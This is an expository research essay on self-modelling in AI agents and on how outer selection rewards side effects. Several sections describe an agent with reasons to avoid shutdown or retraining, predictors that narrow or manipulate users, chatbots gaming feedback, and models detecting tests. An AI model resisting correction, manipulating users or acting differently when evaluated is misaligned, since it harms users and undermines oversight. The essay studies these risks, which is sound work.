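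Similar reasoning applies to an off switch. Suppose AIXI's operators decide every night whether to shut it down for good, with a 10% chance of doing so. If it survives for two months, it will estimate that the nightly decision is almost harmless and have little reason to interfere. If the operators have never come near the switch, its estimate of the danger depends on the weight it initially gave to programs that stop when someone flips the switch. A temporary shutdown need not count as death, because the next percept eventually arrives.

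### Predicting its own actions

One way to include AIXI in its own model is to have it predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse "joint AIXI", whose hypotheses generate the whole history of both actions and percepts. Programs that correctly predicted its actions gain weight, so its own behaviour becomes evidence about the world. Other researchers had usually assumed this approach would fail, but had not proved it.

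The negative result concerns a simple environment in which every percept is a copy of the action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never reliably predicts with certainty that the next percept will match. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls towards zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's model keeps that probability above a fixed positive level.

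The positive result requires normalisation, rescaling the probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. For instance, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. The normalised model learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment that its hypotheses cover and that never stops, whatever the actions are.

Together, the two results imply that in the copying environment the original model keeps assigning some probability to no percept arriving, since rescaling would not help if that probability went to the wrong percept. If this missing probability means death, joint AIXI would keep expecting that it might die in a perfectly safe environment, which is the opposite of ordinary AIXI's error.

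Both results cover the worst possible sequence of actions, whether or not joint AIXI would choose it. The sequences in the negative result are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one, so nobody knows whether it would fail when choosing its own actions. The positive result covers only deterministic environments and does not establish how fast the model learns. Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to random environments, but this is an open problem. Neither result shows that joint AIXI would act well, or that it would avoid destroying itself with the anvil.

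### Making room for the agent

Joint AIXI tries to predict its own actions with programs too weak to compute them. Reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein and colleagues developed, gives the programs more power by letting each one consult a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, will output 1 with a probability above some number p.

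An ordinary oracle would break down if a program queried it about the program's own next output and then did the opposite. A reflective oracle can answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, the threshold in the query. If a program queries whether it will output 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle answers yes half the time. The program therefore outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answer.

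With such an oracle, the agent is the same kind of machine as its hypotheses, so it can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. If it learns that it is in such a world, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) add in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the assumption that all the agents share one is hard to justify. But an algorithm that keeps revising its answers can approach some reflective oracles, which makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than the original.

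Self-AIXI includes the agent in its own model by making it uncertain about its own policy. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues give the agent one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about how it chooses actions. It predicts its future behaviour from its past behaviour, then picks the current action that leads to the most reward if that prediction is correct, without planning its later actions. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

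Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that the agent's hypotheses about itself include its actual policy. They did not construct a set of hypotheses that meets this assumption, but Wyeth and colleagues later did, using reflective oracles. Another assumption concerns how well the agent would do after actions it doesn't take. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it to hold for any choice of hypotheses.

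Wyeth illustrates how that assumption can fail, using the example of an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, values this at 1, and reaches the other island. An agent that predicts its own behaviour might give itself only a 40% chance of swimming after it jumps. It then values jumping at 0.4, which is less than the value of staying, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

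The same lack of trust helps the cleaning robot. Wyeth's "self-reflective AIXI" predicts actions and percepts together, like joint AIXI, but with a reflective oracle. It can learn from experience that it misbehaves in contaminated rooms 70% of the time, value those rooms at 0.3, and choose the safe room. According to Wyeth, planning ahead as AIXI does would give the swimmer confidence but prevent the robot from learning about its own faults. Wyeth has tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but the proof currently has a gap.

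The embedded agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has beliefs about whole universes, itself included. Its predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, serves the same function as the reflective oracle and can reason consistently about universes containing agents that also use it. The agent considers universes with shorter descriptions more likely, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The agent therefore starts out inclined to believe that others resemble it.

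This can change what the agent does. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its copy's choice as fixed will refuse, because refusing gets it more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent that expects its copy to match its choice 95% of the time values cooperating at 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 and refusing at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, so it cooperates. Its prediction about the copy changes with the option it is considering. It almost identifies the copy, a different machine, as itself by the probability test given earlier.

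Orseau and Ring go furthest, modeling the agent as only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Their model covers every way the world could change the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter, who review it, doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

An agent that can predict changes to its own behaviour can also have reasons to prevent them. Suppose the cleaning robot has learned to avoid contaminated rooms because they make it act in ways that earn less reward. Its engineers want to retrain it in a workshop, after which it will no longer take the actions that earn it the most reward. If it can predict this, it has the same reason to avoid the workshop as it had to avoid those rooms. Ordinary AIXI would go in, expecting to choose its own actions afterwards.

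## Training and selection can reward effects the search never considers

Robots can also end up avoiding a workshop when none of them can predict anything about itself. Suppose a company runs 100 cleaning robots, each on a fixed route. Half the routes pass the workshop door, where engineers stop robots for inspections that take up a fifth of their cleaning time. Each month, the company replaces the 20 robots that cleaned the least floor with copies of the 20 that cleaned the most. If the routes are otherwise about equally good, the number of robots that avoid the workshop rises from 50 to 70, then 90, then 100.

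This is outer selection, in which a process such as training, evolution or user choice keeps or alters a searcher according to its real effects. No robot compared a route past the workshop with a route around it, but the surviving routes are in use because they avoid inspection. If the workshop had been on the other side of the building, different routes would have survived. The argument that a planner cannot protect what it does not represent covers only the choices a program makes, and here the selection comes from the company's replacement rule.

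### Two predictors

Suppose a news site wants to predict which articles its users will click. Predictor A is right 70% of the time and leaves its users unchanged. Predictor B starts out right 65% of the time, but the articles it recommends narrow its users' interests, which makes the users easier to predict. B's accuracy rises by one percentage point a day until it reaches 80%. Neither program models changes in its users.

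If the site tests both predictors on last year's clicks, A wins by 70% to 65%, because old clicks cannot change in response to a prediction. If it instead gives each predictor half the live users for 30 days, B averages 76% and wins.

Which predictor wins depends on how long the live test runs and which days the site scores. Over one week, B averages only 68% and loses. Over 11 days, the two predictors tie. But if the site scores only the seventh day, B wins by 71% to 70%.

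B is the worse predictor on any given set of users. If the narrowed interests make users 15 points easier for any program to predict, A would be right 85% of the time on the users B has changed. A would therefore also score higher on a fixed dataset of clicks collected from B's users at the end of the month. B can score higher only when each predictor is tested on its own users. If the site then makes small random changes to B and repeats the live test, it will tend to keep the changes that make users even more predictable.

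### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced this problem and tested for it in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would still not learn that behaviour more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had. If the news site's predictor learns only by reducing its error on each click, the incentive to narrow users' interests is present but hidden, and the month-long comparison reveals it.

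Krueger and colleagues built two very simple "unit tests" to find out which learning algorithms reveal such incentives. Each test offers an intended way to improve performance and another that the learner is supposed to ignore.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. If that variance is above 0.25, making the wrong prediction lowers the total error in the long run.

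The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

By defecting, the agent gains half a point now but loses a whole point at the next step. The experimenters set the agent to consider only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failure because the agent is giving up reward now to improve its later situation.

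Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, much as the cleaning company did. It also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the tests, even though the rewards were the same.

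The outer loop revealed the incentive even when it compared learners after every step, too often for a delayed benefit to appear within one interval. One reason is that an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so its score includes the benefit of its earlier cooperation. Suppose five agents are all cooperating, for a reward of 0 each, and one begins to defect. It gets ½ once, and the outer loop copies it. But from its second defection on, a defector gets −½ while the cooperators still get 0, so the outer loop soon overwrites the defectors.

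Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms, this correlation and a longer time horizon, and ran a control experiment for each. To test the horizon, they used an outer loop that added up rewards over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

One test of the correlation used Q-learning with no outer loop, which keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action. If the agent's previous moves were random, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and it would learn to defect. But an agent that usually repeats its last move mostly receives 0 after cooperating and −½ after defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent went on cooperating most of the time. This is weaker evidence than the other results because it needed a contrived start that included a false memory of losing half a point by defecting. Without that start,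 the agent always learned to defect.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. If the news site swapped A's and B's users every day, A would gain as much as B from the narrowed interests and would stay five points ahead. In the unit tests, swapping cut the failures almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

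Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, and the site showed the network's top choice most prominently. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in that type, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Applying population-based training to 20 networks made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

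The additional shift appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Context swapping did not help in this simulation, probably because the audiences in the different copies drifted apart, so a network suited to one audience was unsuited to the next.

Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", and they built the shifts in interests and audience into it. The useful result is that the networks changed their users more when selection acted on live results, even though the task and the measure of success were the same in both conditions.

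### Selection on live users

Some companies now run an outer loop of this kind on real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 generations of a language model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each generation, the team collects conversations with the current model, trains other models to predict which replies people prefer, and uses those predictions to train a successor. The team then tests the successor on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

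Better replies may explain much of the rise in engagement, since the share of instructions the model followed also rose, from 59.2% to 84.8%. But engagement figures alone cannot show whether the model gave people more of what they wanted or changed what they wanted. Either way, the next generation of models learns from those conversations.

Training on user reactions can also reward the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model for Meta's AI assistant partly on a prediction of which replies would receive a heart. In a live test, the version that gave this prediction the most weight received 28% more hearts than a version that ignored it. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began adding closings such as "Bye!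 Sending Love!", which invite a heart without improving the answer.

In simulations, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that training on user feedback can produce manipulative tactics aimed at particular users, which standard tests may miss. These results don't isolate the effect of outer selection, because a language model can represent users and their reactions and so might be choosing a tactic for its effect.

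A field experiment on a short-video platform is a clearer case. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among the randomly chosen users who were eligible to see the videos, and use remained higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

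Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. The campaign to reduce the recommender's use produced new data about those users, and the recommender learned from it and showed them more. From the outside, the recommender might appear to have resisted the campaign, but this simpler explanation does not require it to represent the campaign, the campaign's purpose or the hours people sleep.

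Live tests can also favour the worse system. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) imagines two models that help people write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the old model succeeds on 30% of difficult ones and the new model on 70%. The new model also writes much better routine emails, which encourages its users to try something difficult next. Over two rounds, the new model succeeds 81% of the time and the old model 87%, so a live test favours the old model. Any fixed set of requests that includes difficult ones favours the new model. Without improving at any task, a model could raise its live score by suggesting easy follow-up tasks.

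Li proves that the two kinds of test must agree if the gap between the models on the old model's requests is at least as large as

(difference between the two mixes of requests) × (range of the new model's success rates).

In the second round, difficult requests make up 1/9 of the old model's requests and 8/9 of the new model's. The gap on the old model's requests is 1/9 × 0.4, or about 0.04. The other side of the condition is 7/9 × 0.2, or about 0.16, so the condition fails and the tests can give different results.

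### The Predict-O-Matic

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that becomes more likely to come true because somebody made it (LessWrong, *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*). Abram Demski's 2019 story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" is about whether a powerful general-purpose predictor would make such prophecies when its training rewards it only for accuracy.

Demski is concerned that ordinary use of a predictor can produce self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose someone keeps asking the predictor what they will do, and tends to follow its predictions. At first the predictions describe the person's habits. Following them makes the person's behaviour more regular, and the predictor learns this more regular pattern, especially the predictions that work well as suggestions. The interaction between person and predictor therefore produces self-fulfilling predictions, although the learning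 algorithm never searches for them.

A forecast of panic buying can work the same way. Every week, a predictor announces what share of a town's drivers will queue for petrol on Friday, and its next forecast is the share that actually queued. If the forecast is below 50%, the share that queues is 5% plus half the forecast. If it is above 50%, people worry about a shortage, and the share is 49% plus half the forecast.

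| First forecast | Week 1 queue | Week 2 | Week 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 17.5% | 13.75% | 10% |
| 60% | 79% | 88.5% | 93.25% | 98% |

The forecast ends up correct in both cases. The predictor does not prefer either outcome, and its first guess determines which one the town gets.

Outer selection adds a preference for predictors whose forecasts cause panic. Suppose a company runs predictors in many towns and scores each on how often it correctly says whether a given driver will queue. A predictor that always says no is right 90% of the time in a town where 10% of drivers queue, while one that always says yes is right 98% of the time in a town where 98% queue. If the company copies its most accurate predictors to the other towns, it also copies their forecast that 98% of drivers will queue, and those towns begin to panic in the first week.

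*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation in which a recommender's decisions similarly changed the outcomes it was learning to predict. A positive decision made a positive outcome 20% more likely, and a negative decision made it 20% less likely. The model started without bias, but over about 10,000 steps of retraining it settled on predictions that matched the altered outcomes. Those predictions were wrong about people's underlying interests by about 0.2 on average, too high for one group and too low for the other. People could keep being recommended things they had once clicked on but did not care about.

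Keeping a predictor ignorant of itself does not stop training from rewarding self-fulfilling forecasts. The petrol predictor represents only the number of drivers who queue, so the example does not depend on the disputed question of whether a more capable predictor would come to treat some machine in its model as itself. Two predictors that know nothing about themselves could also settle on self-fulfilling forecasts together if each learned from news of the other's forecasts. The process requires people to see a forecast before the event from which the predictor will learn, and some oracle designs avoid this by training only on answers that nobody has read.

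### Circuits that used their surroundings

Outer selection can also favor designs that rely on physical effects missing from the designers' description of the system. Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 logic cells on a reconfigurable chip. This was difficult because the circuit had no clock, and each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

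A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. A computer loaded 50 such strings onto the chip one at a time, played each circuit ten half-second bursts of tone and measured its output voltage. For the next generation, it kept the best string unchanged and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those that had scored well. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked perfectly.

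Thompson then fixed the outputs of as many cells as possible without affecting the circuit's behaviour, and found that the circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of those 32 had no wired connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing their outputs made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggests that these cells acted through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

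The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved but made errors outside it. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe circuits that used signals from outside the device. The task was to make ten transistors oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. Of 20 runs, 10 succeeded. Oscillators are very unlikely to arise by chance, so the scoring rule also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified them. The signals were steady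 enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

Other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected. Some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Thompson's search program compared strings of bits, and no string described the temperature or the wiring of the power supply. Its search space was as closed as a chess engine's. But the program measured real circuits instead of predicting their scores, so the argument about planners does not apply to it. Bird and Layzell argue that evolution in a simulation could not practically have produced the radio, because the experimenter would have to specify in advance every way the surroundings can affect a circuit.

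None of these circuits protected what it depended on. For example, the ones that needed the soldering iron did nothing to keep it plugged in. Selection could produce such protection only if some variants were better than others at keeping the iron plugged in and scored higher as a result.

### When a chess engine escapes

A finished chess engine avoids this problem if its effects outside the game have never influenced which version was kept and cannot do so in the future. Freezing the program now is not enough. For example, if the news site stopped changing predictor B after the live test, B would still narrow its users' interests.

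Krueger and colleagues draw a related distinction between removing an incentive and hiding it. If a learner's predictions cannot affect its data, the incentive to change that data is absent. Training offline is a common way to hide an incentive, but a later change to the learning algorithm can reveal it.

A chess engine tuned by self-play influences its own training data. It plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, a training program keeps the changes that win, and stronger play leads to different positions in later games. But these effects stay within chess, and winning is the intended goal. If each side can examine only a fixed number of positions per move, and the rules alone decide the result, the engine cannot improve its score by affecting the computer or the people around it. It then meets the condition, provided that nobody later selects versions for something else, such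 as how long people keep playing against them.

Timed games on a shared computer may not meet this condition. Tuning would favour a variant that took memory from its rivals, as in the timed search for sorting programs.

The way developers score interrupted games can also affect which variant tuning selects. Suppose two variants both average 0.6 points per finished game, but one finishes its games in 40 moves and the other in 80. The power has a 1% chance of failing at each move, and the developers score an interrupted game as a draw, worth 0.5. The quick variant finishes 67% of its games and averages 0.567, while the slow one finishes 45% and averages 0.545. Tuning would favour the quick variant, which would seem to be hurrying to finish before a shutdown, although no position it searches records whether the power is on. If the developers instead resumed each interrupted game from the last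 position, both variants would average 0.6 and tuning would not favour speed.

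## Whether learned world models come to include the learner

A chess engine's positions leave out the engine and its power supply because the programmers had no need to include them. When a program learns its world model from data, nobody specifies what a state contains. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the data well, so the model comes to represent whatever helps it predict. That may include the program itself if the program has left traces in the data.

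Suppose a model runs on a server in an office building's basement and forecasts the building's electricity use from past meter readings. It retrains every night from 2 to 4 a.m., which adds 30 kilowatts. An engineer's formula based on the weather and the number of people at work would be 30 kilowatts too low for those two hours. The learned model will pick up the nightly rise, because that reduces its error. Part of the model then represents the model's own computation, but only as something that happens at 2 a.m. The model does not represent the rise as its own effect, because its prediction of the rise does not depend on which answer it is about to give.

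How much a world model learns about the learner depends on its training data. An agent's recorded experience, human writing and a model's own earlier output contain traces of different parts of the learner.

### Bodies and endings

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns more than 150 tasks, from video games to controlling simulated robots. One neural network, the world model, learns from the agent's experience to predict what follows from an action. Two other networks learn from the sequences it predicts. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and the actor chooses actions.

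The world model's predictions include the agent's body. Given five images of a four-legged robot and a list of its upcoming actions, the model predicts the next 45 images. The predicted movements depend on the actions, so the model represents the body as something the agent controls. This link does not have to be learned in training, because the designers feed the agent's actions into the model.

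The world model also contains a "continue predictor", which estimates at each step whether the episode, a single run of the task, will go on. The flag c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. It enters the formula from which the critic learns:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate of later reward, and γ is a discount of 0.997 per step. The number λ sets the balance between the critic's estimate and the rewards predicted further ahead. When c is 0, only the current reward remains.

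Suppose an agent playing Minecraft can dig beside lava for a reward of 1, with a 20% chance of dying, or take a safe path for a reward of 0.5. The rest of the game is worth 10 if the agent survives. Digging is worth 1 + 0.997 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.98 and the safe path is worth 0.5 + 0.997 × 10 = 10.47, so the agent takes the safe path. Without the flag, the agent would value digging at 10.97 and choose it. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds such a predictor to an earlier Dreamer because the agent would otherwise pursue rewards in states it cannot reach because the episode has ended. DreamerV2, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), has a "discount predictor" that does the same job.

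In the Minecraft experiments, an episode ends when the player dies or 30 minutes have passed. The program keeps running, and the agent starts again in a new world. It learns to keep the player alive, but nothing in the game represents the processor the agent runs on.

Whether the flag covers an off switch depends on what the designers record as an ending. Suppose a warehouse robot has 1,000 recorded runs, and a supervisor stopped 100 of them, 90 near the packing desk. If the designers log each stop as the end of an episode, the continue predictor learns that runs tend to end near the desk, and the robot learns to keep away from it. The model doesn't need a variable for the supervisor, just as some of AIXI's hypotheses don't need one for death. If the designers instead discard the interrupted runs, the remaining data will contain no sign that anyone stops the robot.

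A later version, Dreamer 4, learned its world model from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The program practised only inside the model's predictions, then found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long games. The program does not appear in the recordings, but the model still predicts a body that moves with the program's actions, because the program takes over the human player's controls. Dreamer 4's formula for future reward keeps the flag for endings, although the main description of the network mentions learned predictors only for actions, rewards and values.

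Dreamer 4 is also deliberately designed to keep the agent's current task out of the world model. Some of the network's internal inputs carry the task, and the part that predicts the world has no access to them. Otherwise it might, for example, predict that iron is about to appear because the agent's task is to mine iron. The task can therefore affect the predictions only through the agent's actions. This barrier is meant to keep the predictions accurate, and it hides the agent's task but not its body.

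### AI systems in the training text

A language model learns by predicting text, including news reports, research papers and company announcements about AI. Predicting this text well takes some knowledge of who builds AI systems, how they test them and when they withdraw them. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes how a model can use such knowledge to detect that it is being tested, by recalling well-known benchmarks, such as the maths problems in GSM8K, from its training text.

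A model can finish a news story about an AI system being switched off, but nothing in the story indicates that the system is the model itself. The text about AI that a model learns from also predates the model, so most of it concerns earlier systems.

Developers usually tell a model which model it is. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) note that if a model correctly states that it is GPT-4o from OpenAI, the fact probably came from later training or from its prompt. The model can then combine this fact with what it learned from text. Suppose the training text includes a report that a company withdraws its models after a year, and the model learns from its prompt that this company released it eleven months ago. The model can infer that its own withdrawal is near, although no document mentions it. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore let a model apply general knowledge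 about AI systems to its own situation, unless developers filter such reports out of the training data.

That knowledge covers different parts of the learner than Dreamer's experience does. It can include operators, off switches and successors, which rarely appear in a video game. But it need not include anything about the particular computer running the model.

### Models that read their own output

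A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) explains that during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts text it cannot influence, so recognising its own writing would not help it. Later training turns the model into an assistant, whose outputs become its inputs.

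G. and Lindsey looked for recognition in the model's confidence about the next word, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more words. It is 0.69 nats for two equally likely words and 0.06 nats when one word has a probability of 99% and the other 1%.

The assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B read answers to the same 20 prompts written by itself and four other models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers. When the other models read one another's answers, each also had the lowest entropy on its own, so the result does not simply reflect one model writing unusually predictable prose. The difference was almost absent in Llama's pretrained version and in assistant models with around 2 billion parameters, but was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with around 70 billion.

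This kind of recognition may not involve any concept of a self. G. and Lindsey trace part of it to an internal measure of how unexpected each incoming word is, given the model's predictions. A model's own words usually score low on this measure. Similarly, a person might find their own handwriting easy to read without noticing that it is theirs.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether Llama could report that someone else had begun its answer. For example, they asked it to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". In five topics where the model reliably detected this, it gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone else had begun the answer. The researchers then replaced the model's stored representation of the question with one from a question about haggis. Similar replacements across the five topics lowered the probability to below 1% in four and to 16% in the fifth. The model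 had apparently been comparing the answer with a stored intention.

The part of the replacement that carried information about surprise did not affect the verdict. The model therefore uses a different mechanism to report a foreign beginning from the one that makes it more confident when it reads its own text.

This may help to explain an earlier negative result, since a model can respond differently to its own text without being able to name the author. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that language models did about as well as chance when asked which of ten models had written a passage. When asked whether they had written it themselves, most of them rarely said yes.

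### Whether compression favours a self

Demski's imaginary Predict-O-Matic prompted a dispute about whether a powerful predictor would come to identify some machine in its world model as itself. Those who expect this start from the premise that training tends to favour simple models. They argue that if the data contains enough about the predictor, its world model must include a model of the predictor. The network would then hold much the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its description of that machinery. A simpler network would use the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself, and on their view this sharing would amount to a self.

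Sceptics reply that the prediction machinery is not in the data. A file-compression program gets no special advantage when it compresses its own source code, although in one sense it already contains that code. Likewise, people have brains but need neuroscience to find out how brains work. The other side answers that simplicity concerns the trained network, not the data. Almost everything about how a neural network predicts is learned, so the machinery counts towards the network's complexity. People also know a good deal about what they will do, even if they know nothing about neurons.

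Both arguments depend on how often the predictor's behaviour appears in the data. Suppose the world model has to predict the answers of a machine M, which is the computer running the model. A second copy of the prediction machinery would take a million bits. A rule that M gives the same answers as the world model would takes 1,000 bits. A rough summary of M, such as that it is usually right, takes 200 bits but adds 2 extra bits of error for each of M's answers in the data. The rule is better if the data contains more than 400 of M's answers, and the rough summary is better if it contains fewer. If it contains none, representing M adds bits without reducing error.

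Even the shared rule is not enough for identification. It predicts what the network would normally answer and gives the same prediction for every option under consideration, so it only describes M, though very accurately. Identification also requires the fact that M's next answer is the one the planner is now choosing.

The rule would work almost as well for a slightly older version of the same network, or for a copy on another computer, so compression alone would not determine which of them is the self.

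Sharing machinery can also lead to a loop. If a question depends on M's answer to the same question, the network has to predict itself predicting itself, and so on. It needs some way to stop, perhaps by falling back on the rough summary. Sceptics add that a predictor has no access to its answer until it has finished computing it. The dispute changes if training scores the predictor on events that its own forecasts influence, since this can favour self-fulfilling predictions whether or not the predictor models itself.

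### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict its own answers better than another model can, which is close to testing the shared rule. They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its answer to a prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with its prediction.

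At first the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of tasks and tested it on six other sets. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the only source of information, neither model should have had a consistent advantage.

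| Model whose answers are predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so the advantage cannot be due to one model being more capable. More examples did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 of them. But for the older GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points.

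In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then asked it to predict its behaviour on prompts where its answers had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour.

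Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out what they would answer and then reading off its second character. This would use the same machinery for answering and for predicting answers, which supports the compression argument. But the models needed training before they could do it well, which supports the sceptics' view that such knowledge does not arise automatically. The skill was also narrow. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and the training did not consistently improve their results on tests of broader self-knowledge or of coordination with copies of themselves.

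*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews similar evidence. In one experiment, models needed less data to learn to explain themselves than to learn to explain another model. In another, on judgements about language, the advantage of self-reports came largely from similarity between models. One would expect this if a model's machinery helps it predict anything that works like it, including closely related models.

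Other researchers alter a model's internal activity and ask the model to describe any change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that added the activity pattern for text in capital letters while a model handled a simple request. In some trials the model reported something loud and intense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds at least a limited ability to detect such changes, strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models it tested.

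Some apparent self-knowledge has simpler explanations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes how Song and colleagues asked models to report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the text alone. In the experiments that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple statistical classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model's own reports. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models can pass standard tests of how well they describe internal activity without any access to that activity.

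These objections weaken the evidence for reports about internal states more than they weaken the evidence from Binder and colleagues, who gave an outside model the same kind of examples for comparison. Their results show at most that some models can learn to predict their own short answers. The tasks did not require the models to represent the computers they ran on or the people who could switch them off.

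### Recognising a test

Many recent models can detect when they are being tested, which is a part of their situation that depends on their operators. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 conversations came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study scored higher than the company's older ones.

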